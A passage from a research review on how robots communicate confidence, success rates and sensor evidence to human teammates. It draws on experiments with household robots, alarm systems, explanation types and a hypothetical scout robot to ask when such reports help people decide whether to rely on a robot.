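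Which error does more harm depends on the task. In the grid, someone who trusts a robot with no chance of success ends with 0 points instead of the 2 they would have kept by aborting. Someone who aborts because a robot that was certain to succeed reported low confidence ends with 2 points instead of 5. Underconfidence can therefore lose more points than overconfidence. The order is reversed in the later version of the scout mission. Gear takes 40 seconds and an injury takes three minutes, so going into a dangerous building unprotected loses 140 seconds compared with wearing gear, while wearing gear needlessly loses 40.

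Some of the grid robot's supposedly accurate reports may also have been wrong. Conlon and colleagues describe simulations of the robot's normal driving plan, but the poor driver followed that plan only half the time. Unless the researchers adjusted the simulations for the poor driver, its reports were too confident, and the reduction in failures would understate what accurate reports can do.

People's control choices changed with the reports, but the analysis doesn't show how many failures the wrong reports caused, because the researchers left the random reports out of their test of task outcomes.

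### Reading a household robot's success rate

Users may ask a robot that runs on a large learned model to do household jobs it has never tried. They could then see an estimate of its chance of success, or its record on a similar job. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how people without robotics training interpret this information in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*. They recruited 112 people online and analysed the answers of 101.

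The experiment used 16 tasks from published robot tests, such as closing an oven door or moving a banana to the sink. For each task, participants saw some combination of four items:

- the robot's estimated success rate on the task
- the way it was most likely to fail
- its past success rate on a similar task
- a way it had failed at that similar task

The researchers presented recorded success rates as the robot's own predictions, so the estimates were accurate. Participants rated the robot, then watched a video of it succeeding or failing. The researchers chose the video at random, with the chance of showing a success equal to the recorded success rate.

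The higher the rate, the more comfortable people felt about having the robot do the task in their home. The researchers estimated that the rate explained about 26% of the variation in comfort, while the number of items on display explained about 1%.

It is less clear what a figure such as 60% meant to participants. Sheidlower and colleagues asked how confident and comfortable they felt, but not how often they expected a robot with that figure to succeed. Five participants described using a threshold. One said anything below 70% "felt iffy", so a 60% robot would have fallen below that person's threshold even though it succeeds more often than not.

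The 60% in the study came from a robot that put a can of coke in a basket in three of five attempts. Participants saw both the fraction and the percentage, so they could tell how little evidence there was. With five attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 15% to 95%, so a user who takes 60% as the robot's true success rate is far more certain than the evidence justifies.

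When participants were most confident that the robot would succeed, its estimated success rate averaged only about 76%, which the researchers saw as a possible sign of miscalibration. This is weak evidence that participants expected too much, because only one of the 16 tasks had a rate above 80%. Even if participants had reserved their highest confidence for the eight best tasks, the average would have been only 82.5%.

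Only the estimated rate significantly improved people's predictions of success or failure, and even with it they were right just 61.9% of the time. We can use the recorded rates for the 16 tasks to calculate how well some simple rules would have done.

| Way of predicting | Share right |
|---|---|
| Always expect success | about 66% |
| Expect success if the rate for this task is above 50% | about 76% |
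| Expect success if the rate for the similar task is above 50% | about 49% |
| Participants who saw the estimated rate | 61.9% |

Participants did worse than someone who expected success every time, partly because of the scoring. Sheidlower and colleagues asked people whether they agreed that they were confident of success, rather than asking for a prediction. They counted agreement as a prediction of success and a neutral answer as a prediction of failure. A cautious person looking at a success rate of 70% might well choose "neutral", and would then be marked wrong most of the time.

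The third row shows a problem with past results. Most people (84%) agreed that the success rate on a similar task was useful, compared with 79% for the estimate, but it was a poor guide to the requested task. The two tasks' success rates differed by 30 percentage points on average. Assuming the overall average of 66% for every task would have been off by only about 19 points.

Three laboratory members had matched the tasks by the skills they seemed to need, and the matches look sensible. Moving a can of soup to the refrigerator resembles moving a bottle of tea there, but the robot managed the soup four times out of five and the tea once. Some of these gaps are due to the small number of attempts. The rest suggest that tasks a person finds similar may not be similar for a learned model. Nineteen participants wrote that the value of past results depended on how similar the tasks were. They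 were right to be careful, but they had no good way to judge which tasks were similar for the model.

Participants were split, with 31 preferring the robot's past results and 30 preferring its estimates. Some preferred past results because they had actually happened. Those results are good evidence about the old task, but a user with a new request needs evidence about the new task.

Descriptions of likely failures made people feel better informed but not more comfortable, and did not significantly improve predictions. A majority still found descriptions of failures useful (63% for likely failures and 71% for past ones). Such descriptions are useful because tasks with the same success rate can fail in different ways. For example, the robot had an 80% success rate both at closing an oven door and at moving a pot to the sink. When it failed to close the door, it left it open, but when it failed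 to move the pot, it could push it towards the edge of the stove. A user can therefore leave the robot alone to close the door but should probably stay nearby while it moves the pot.

People who met a real robot also raised concerns about how bad a failure would be. Sheidlower and colleagues set up a robot arm in a university lobby, where it repeatedly tried to put soup cans on a shelf, and questioned 14 people who watched it. One worried about a can falling on a ceramic tile floor. Another wanted to know whether a failure would damage anything or hurt anyone. A success rate doesn't measure how bad a failure would be, and people need to know both to decide whether to let the robot try.

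### Before the task or during it

In *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, Norton, Admoni and colleagues distinguish self-assessments by when the robot makes them. An assessment before the task predicts performance, one during the task helps the team adapt, and one afterwards can inform later missions. The grid robot's report helps people decide who should do the job, while the scout's figure helps them decide when to override a verdict.

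The grid's bonus scheme illustrates what a single confidence figure at the start leaves out. Suppose the robot has a 50% chance of success because 10 of the 30 squares on its route contain debris close to craters, but a person can drive through those squares safely. Letting the robot drive the whole way earns 2.5 points on average, and driving the whole way by hand earns 2. Taking over for just the 10 dangerous squares earns 4, after a 1-point deduction. To do that, the operator needs to know where the danger is, which a map or a warning on the way can show but a report of "fair" confidence at the start can't.

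Researchers tried live confidence displays almost a decade before the grid experiment. In 2013, Munjal Desai, Poornima Kaniarasu, Aaron Steinfeld, Holly Yanco and colleagues published work on people who shared control with a robot while it displayed its confidence. They wanted a user's trust at each moment to match the robot's performance (Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2013, *Robot confidence and trust alignment*). Yanco's lecture slides, *Designing Robots for Humans*, report that with feedback, operators divided control between themselves and the robot more effectively, but they switched modes more often and had a heavier workload, and their trust did not differ.

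The joint project's summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, reports the same workload result but also reports that status feedback can improve trust. The two accounts may draw on different experiments or measures. The clearest benefit was in how people used the robot, as in the grid experiment.

Yanco also notes that an early drop in a robot's reliability affects trust differently from a later one, and that a questionnaire given after the run can miss this difference. Conlon and colleagues measured trust only after each group of tasks, so if a low confidence report prepared people for an early failure and softened its effect on trust, they might have missed it.

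Yanco advises giving operators feedback only when the robot is failing. This saves attention, but operators then have to assume that silence means the robot is working. A robot would also be silent if it had a fault its monitor missed or had lost its radio link. A brief, regular signal that the monitor is running would rule out a lost link and take little attention, but it would not reveal the missed fault.

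A confidence report made before the task also goes out of date. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* gives the example of a search after a disaster, where falling debris can block a route that was clear when the robot set off. In the paper's method, the robot issues a new confidence report only when something unexpected happens. The supervisor gets fewer messages than with a constant display, and more recent information than with a single report at the start.

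The new report can be more or less favorable than the old one. If a route turns out to be easier than the robot expected, the supervisor can hand back control and attend to something else. A system that only calls for help would not signal this. The researchers tested the method on simulated and real robots and demonstrated it with a person, but the demonstration was too small to show whether people make better decisions with it.

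Such updates matter most when the supervisor has other work. In *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, 21 people did other tasks while working with a real ground robot that predicted its competence before exploring an area and revised the prediction on the way. The researchers wanted to know whether these predictions helped people divide their attention. A single report at the start would be of limited help, because it can't indicate when to check on the robot.

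An alert can also let the person decide whether to help. In the physical study in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people supervised a four-legged Spot robot exploring outdoors, where it could get stuck in narrow passages or go back and forth without making progress. When an alert appeared and they judged that the robot needed help, they placed a waypoint on the map, and the robot went there before continuing by itself. With this procedure, people can learn which alerts are unnecessary by ignoring one and watching whether the robot frees itself, which they couldn't do if they took over at every alert.

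## What does evidence add in other tasks, alone or beside a confidence figure?

Evidence helps most when people can use it to check a particular verdict. In experiments with alarms, people who could look at the data behind an alarm made far fewer mistakes but had less time for other work. A rough confidence grade on each alarm saved some of that time by showing which ones to check. Evidence is less useful when people can't interpret it, which may have been the problem with a robot whose touch readings appeared on screen.

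### Touch readings and a sequence of steps

In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) taught a robot to open medicine bottles, some with safety caps that turn only after a push or a pinch. A video doesn't show how hard the robot is pressing. The robot chose its actions using two models trained on 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with force sensors. One model predicted the next action from touch, and the other from the sequences of steps that had opened bottles before.

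The researchers showed 150 people two videos of the robot trying to open the same bottle, once successfully and once not. One group saw only the videos. A second also saw a picture of the gripper, coloured from green for no force to red for high force. A third saw a live diagram of the steps the robot was planning, and a fourth saw both displays. At the end of each video, the fifth read a short text about why the robot had succeeded or failed.

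Everyone then rated their trust in the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. Finally, they watched a new attempt with no explanation and repeatedly predicted the robot's next action from eight options.

| Shown with the videos | Trust (0 to 100) | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Touch readings | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Steps | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Steps and touch readings | 82.6 | 64.4% |
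| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |

The steps significantly raised both trust and correct predictions, with or without the touch readings. The touch readings alone did not significantly raise either, and adding them to the steps made almost no difference.

Correct predictions are closer to a test of understanding than a measure of trust, although Edmonds and colleagues treat them as a second measure of trust. The text summary improved people's predictions without raising their trust. Someone can also distrust a robot because they predict it will fail.

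With 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that touch readings are useless. The 95% confidence interval for their effect on trust runs from about −4.5 to 12.5 points, which includes the 10-point gain from the steps. The difference between the touch group and the steps group was not significant either.

The touch readings helped the robot itself, which opened significantly more bottles with both models than with either alone. On the bottle with the pinch cap, the touch model did better than the step model. But a viewer who sees a red gripper doesn't know how much force the cap requires. The scout's sensor report is easier to use because software has already turned the camera image into "no gunmen". For the scout, the equivalent of the red gripper would be a display of the microphone's sound levels.

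Nobody in this experiment had to decide whether to rely on the robot, and no sensor was broken. The results therefore show what helps people follow a robot's actions, but not what helps them catch its mistakes.

### Eight ways to support the same advice

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022), a Georgia Tech study, compared confidence figures directly with other kinds of explanation. Its 286 participants answered multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, such as which season would suit a hiker with allergies. A virtual agent, pictured as a small humanoid robot, suggested an answer to each question and was right on nine of the 14 main ones.

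The researchers divided people into eight groups. All eight got suggestions from an agent, and seven also got an explanation with each suggestion. Afterwards, people rated how well they could understand and use the explanations, and how much they trusted the agent.

| Explanation | Rating of the explanation | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The second-likeliest answer, and what would have to change to make it the likeliest | 177 | 64.7 |
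| Three similar past cases | 172 | 66.2 |
| A sentence naming the most relevant detail | 170 | 63.5 |
| A relevance score for each detail | 167 | 61.8 |
| The share of experts who chose the answer | 166 | 60.5 |
| A decision tree | 164 | 61.0 |
| None | 158 | 63.1 |
| A table with the probability of each answer | 145 | 61.3 |

People felt best informed when an explanation told them what would have changed the answer. They rated a table of probabilities significantly lower than every other explanation. The table also scored lower than no explanation, but not significantly.

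The type of explanation didn't significantly affect any objective measure, including how many questions people got right, how long they took, and how often they followed right or wrong suggestions. It didn't significantly affect trust either. People who rated their explanations higher got slightly more answers right, but the correlation was only 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

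One likely reason is that the explanations gave people no warning of the agent's mistakes. The researchers wrote them by hand, and each wrong answer came with an explanation supporting it. They note that the agent never said it was unsure. The scout, by contrast, reported lower confidence at some of the buildings where it was wrong. People answering everyday questions could also rely on their own common sense, while the scout's teammates had no other information about what was behind the door.

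The experiment is therefore good evidence that people don't find a table of probabilities explanatory, but weak evidence about whether an accurate confidence figure helps them decide.

The wording of a figure also affected how well people felt they understood the agent's reasoning. One group saw a table giving the four answers probabilities such as 85%, 10%, 5% and 0%, while another read a sentence such as "85% of experts agreed on this answer." Ratings of understanding averaged 65 for the sentence and 35 for the table. Silva and colleagues describe the two as presenting the same probability, but acknowledge that the sentence also attributes the figure to experts, which gives people a reason to believe it. A robot that had calculated 85% from its own sensors couldn't honestly use that sentence. The scout's "I am 78% confident" is also a sentence, but it gives no source for the figure.

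### When people check the data behind an alarm

An ordinary alarm only signals that there is a problem. Its designers can add a rating of how likely the alarm is to be right, which is a coarse confidence report, or give operators access to the raw data.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied access to raw data in four experiments with 256 people. In a simulated chemical plant control room, participants did sums to order chemicals while an automatic system inspected containers of the finished product and showed a red light for a bad one. Participants could then send the container for reworking or let it pass.

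The system detected 80% of bad containers but also raised an alarm for 40% of good ones, so an alarm only doubled the odds that a container was bad. The researchers varied the share of correct alarms from 10% in one group to 90% in another by changing how common bad containers were.

In the first experiment, people had no raw data. When half or fewer of the alarms were correct, 16 of 35 people eventually ignored more than 90% of them, which is known as the "cry-wolf" effect. Ignoring alarms was reasonable for people who had mostly false ones, because they had no way to tell which were real.

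In the second experiment, people could open an image of the container that always revealed whether it was bad. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared, and people with the least reliable alarms made the best decisions about them because they checked more. When only 10% of alarms were correct, people checked most of them, and 98% of their decisions about alarms were right. When 90% of alarms were correct, people more often obeyed without looking, and 87% of their decisions were right.

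Each check took about eight seconds, during which people couldn't work on their orders. In the three groups with the least reliable alarms, people completed an average of 60.5 orders per session, about a fifth fewer than the 74.7 in the first experiment.

By a rough calculation from the scoring rules, checking was worthwhile only if a person would otherwise have been wrong more than about 30% of the time. People earned 1.5 points per order and completed about one every ten seconds when they weren't checking, so each check lost them about 1.2 points. A right decision about a container earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 2, so a check gained 4 points when it prevented a mistake. Someone who ignored alarms that were correct 10% of the time would be wrong 10% of the time, so checking one of these alarms would gain 0.4 points on average and lose about 1.2.

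Manzey and colleagues call this "over-checking". People accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container, but not a 10% risk of passing a bad one, although they lost the same number of points for either mistake. Their caution could be sensible in a real plant. If passing a bad container made a difference of 12 points instead of 4, checking even the least reliable alarms would be worthwhile.

The last two experiments made checking harder. In the third, people had to look at two measurements, which took about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less often, but the overall pattern stayed the same. In the fourth, a check took eight seconds again, but people also had to open and close valves in the right order. When 10% of alarms were correct, they now ignored most of them, and when 70% were correct, they obeyed most without checking. Checking remained the most common response when 30% or 50% were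 correct. Being busy led people to save their checks for the more uncertain alarms, which is closer to what the scoring rewarded.

Busy people also checked reassuring results less often. In the second experiment, when 93% of the green lights were correct, people checked about 40% of them without the extra task and about 9% with it. This matters for a robot like the scout, because all its deadly mistakes are verdicts of "safe".

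### A confidence grade beside the raw data

In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey tested confidence and evidence separately and together, using the same simulated plant with 60 new people. Half had an ordinary red alarm. The other half had a graded system, which showed an amber warning when a container might be bad and a red alarm when it very probably was. In each half, some people could check the raw data and others couldn't.

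| | Ordinary alarm | Amber warning | Red alarm in the graded system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No raw data: people obeyed | about 70% | 31% | 99% |
| Raw data available: people checked | 92% | 92% | 37% |
| Raw data available: people obeyed without checking | 1% | 1% | 63% |

Without raw data, people with the graded system made fewer wrong decisions, because they obeyed nearly all the red alarms and ignored most of the amber warnings. With raw data, both groups made few mistakes, and the grades no longer affected accuracy.

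The grades still saved time. Both systems flagged 68 of every 100 containers, but the percentages in the table work out to about 63 checks with the ordinary alarm and about 54 with the graded system. People with the graded system also completed more orders, with or without raw data. Raw data mainly made decisions more accurate, while the grades helped people decide where to spend their time.

The benefit of combining a confidence figure with evidence seems to depend on how hard the evidence is to check. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (*Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*) found that graded alarms had no advantage over ordinary ones when the raw data took more effort to reach. More grades may help, however. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*) found that people made fewer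 wrong decisions with a four-stage system than with a three-stage one or an ordinary alarm. A percentage is a much finer scale, but this result doesn't show that people would treat 78% differently from 81%.

These results apply only partly to the scout. The raw data in the plant were always correct, so checking them removed all doubt. The scout's readings include those of its broken camera, so its teammate still has to judge which sensor to trust. The plant experiments also didn't involve finding out what was wrong with the alarm.

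The control-room results suggest that a scout could report its confidence first and give its sensor readings on request. People in the control room opened the raw data only when they wanted it, whereas the scout sends a sentence for each sensor at every building. But a teammate would rarely request the readings at 99% confidence, and some of the camera's misses come with that figure. The robot would therefore have to store its readings so that a teammate who met an unexpected gunman could look up what the camera had reported.

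### Adding uncertainty to a robot's reasons

Other experiments have given people an agent's reasons first and then added its uncertainty. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reviews several of them. In one, by Mercado and colleagues (2016), an intelligent agent gave advice that was sometimes wrong.

| Information added | Correct use of the agent's advice | Correct rejection of its advice |
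|---|---|---|
| Reasons, added to basic information | up 11% | up 12% |
| Uncertainty, added to basic information and reasons | up 2% | up 14% |

The uncertainty information mainly helped people reject bad advice, even though they already had the agent's reasons. This is some of the best evidence that the two kinds of information aren't interchangeable. But no group had the uncertainty information without the reasons, so the experiment can't show how much the reasons would have added to a confidence figure.

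Other results in the review are less consistent. Stowers and colleagues (2017) found that information about uncertainty improved performance, but did not find that it raised trust. Kunze and colleagues (2019) found that such information raised trust and helped people take over from an automated system, but also increased their workload. Most of the other experiments on the subject found no increase in workload.

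The committee behind the review doubts that people can absorb long explanations while they are busy. It suggests giving them before a decision, when there is time, or after the action. For the scout, that would favour a short message at the door and a fuller account of the readings between missions.

### A message with three parts

A robot can also combine the two kinds of information in one message. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, proposed in 2024 that a robot report three things:

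- which of its assumptions have failed
- its present chance of success
- what that chance would be if a particular assumption held

They build on the method described earlier, in which small programs check a robot's assumptions and a model predicts success from past cases. To calculate the third item, the robot changes the result of one check and reruns the prediction.

They demonstrated this with a simulated robot that had to arrange nine blocks on a table. Early in one run, it reported about a 5% chance of success and added that the chance would have been 75% if an assumption about gripping the blocks had held. Seconds later that assumption held, and the robot's estimate rose to about 75%. It then reported that the chance would be 90% if another assumption, about reaching some blocks, also held.

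This message includes a warning and a possible remedy. A supervisor who saw only "5%" would know to step in, but not what to fix.

The "would have been" figure needs caution, because the model learned only which checks tended to go with success in 47 training runs. If two assumptions usually fail together, changing only one describes a situation that was rare or absent in the training runs. The figure proved accurate in the example, but one run isn't enough to tell how often that happens.

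Cao and colleagues judged the explanations themselves and did not test the messages on users. They point out that they understood the terms because they had designed the system. The example messages list five failed assumptions by their software names, such as "hasPossession", which would mean little to anyone else. The second message still lists the gripping assumption as failed, although the paper says that assumption held by then. A user who noticed this would have reason to doubt the figures beside it.

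Two other experiments are relevant to whether people would like such messages. In the Georgia Tech comparison, the explanation people rated highest also described what would change the answer, but it didn't improve their decisions. LeMasurier (2024) compared robots that predicted and explained a problem before it happened with robots that explained a failure afterwards. People put more trust in the robots that warned them, and found their explanations easier to understand and better timed. Neither result shows that such messages would help people choose a better remedy.

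The third part of the message could help the scout's teammate. In the earlier example of conflicting sensors, the robot is 73% confident that the building is safe, but the chance is only 23% if the camera is dead. Suppose the teammate started with a 5% suspicion that the camera was dead, and has since met two gunmen it missed. After this latest conflict between the sensors, they should be about 95% sure that the camera is dead. Weighting the two figures by these odds (0.05 × 73% + 0.95 × 23%) gives about a 25% chance that the building is safe.

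A teammate would need both kinds of message for this, because they would have to count the camera's misses from the readings and combine the figures. Few people would do this calculation at the door of a building, but they could follow a simpler rule and use the second figure once they believe the camera is broken.

### Wording and length

A message with more parts is not necessarily longer. This version of the scout's sensor report has 17 words, half as many as the original, and also includes two figures: "73% safe. Chemicals: none. Camera: no gunmen. Microphone: suspicious talk. If the camera is broken, 23% safe."

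This style has some support from *Explainable Autonomy*, in which Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) wrote explanations for the behaviour of unmanned vehicles, based on what an expert said while thinking aloud. In an online study with operators, the best explanations gave several possible reasons in few words. A scout with conflicting sensors could report, "Camera may have missed a gunman, or microphone may have raised a false alarm." If it named only the more likely reason, it could direct its teammate to the wrong part.

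But a message can be too compressed. The Georgia Tech participants found a table of figures much harder to understand than a sentence, even though the table contained more information. The 17-word message is somewhere between the two, and a designer would need to test it with users before relying on it.

People may also give a confidence figure less weight when a description comes with it, as happened with anecdotal evidence in the 1989 study by Hendrickx and colleagues. A phrase such as "friendly conversation" is easy to picture, so a teammate who reads it may pay less attention to a low confidence figure beside it.

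The harm from neglecting the confidence figure depends on whether the figure is right. If all the sensors work and the robot's model of them is accurate, the figure already gives each reading its proper weight, and people who neglect it will make worse decisions. If the camera has a fault the robot hasn't detected, the figure is too high, and a teammate who pays more attention to the robot's report of suspicious talk than to "73% safe" is closer to the truth.

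Researchers could test whether descriptions crowd out numbers by giving a scout robot's human teammates a confidence report, a sensor report or both. In some buildings, the confidence figure and the most vivid sensor reading would support opposite decisions. The robot's camera would work for half the teams and be dead for the other half. If descriptions do crowd out numbers, people who get both reports should follow the vivid reading more often than the figure justifies when the camera works. The same tendency should make them safer when the camera is dead.
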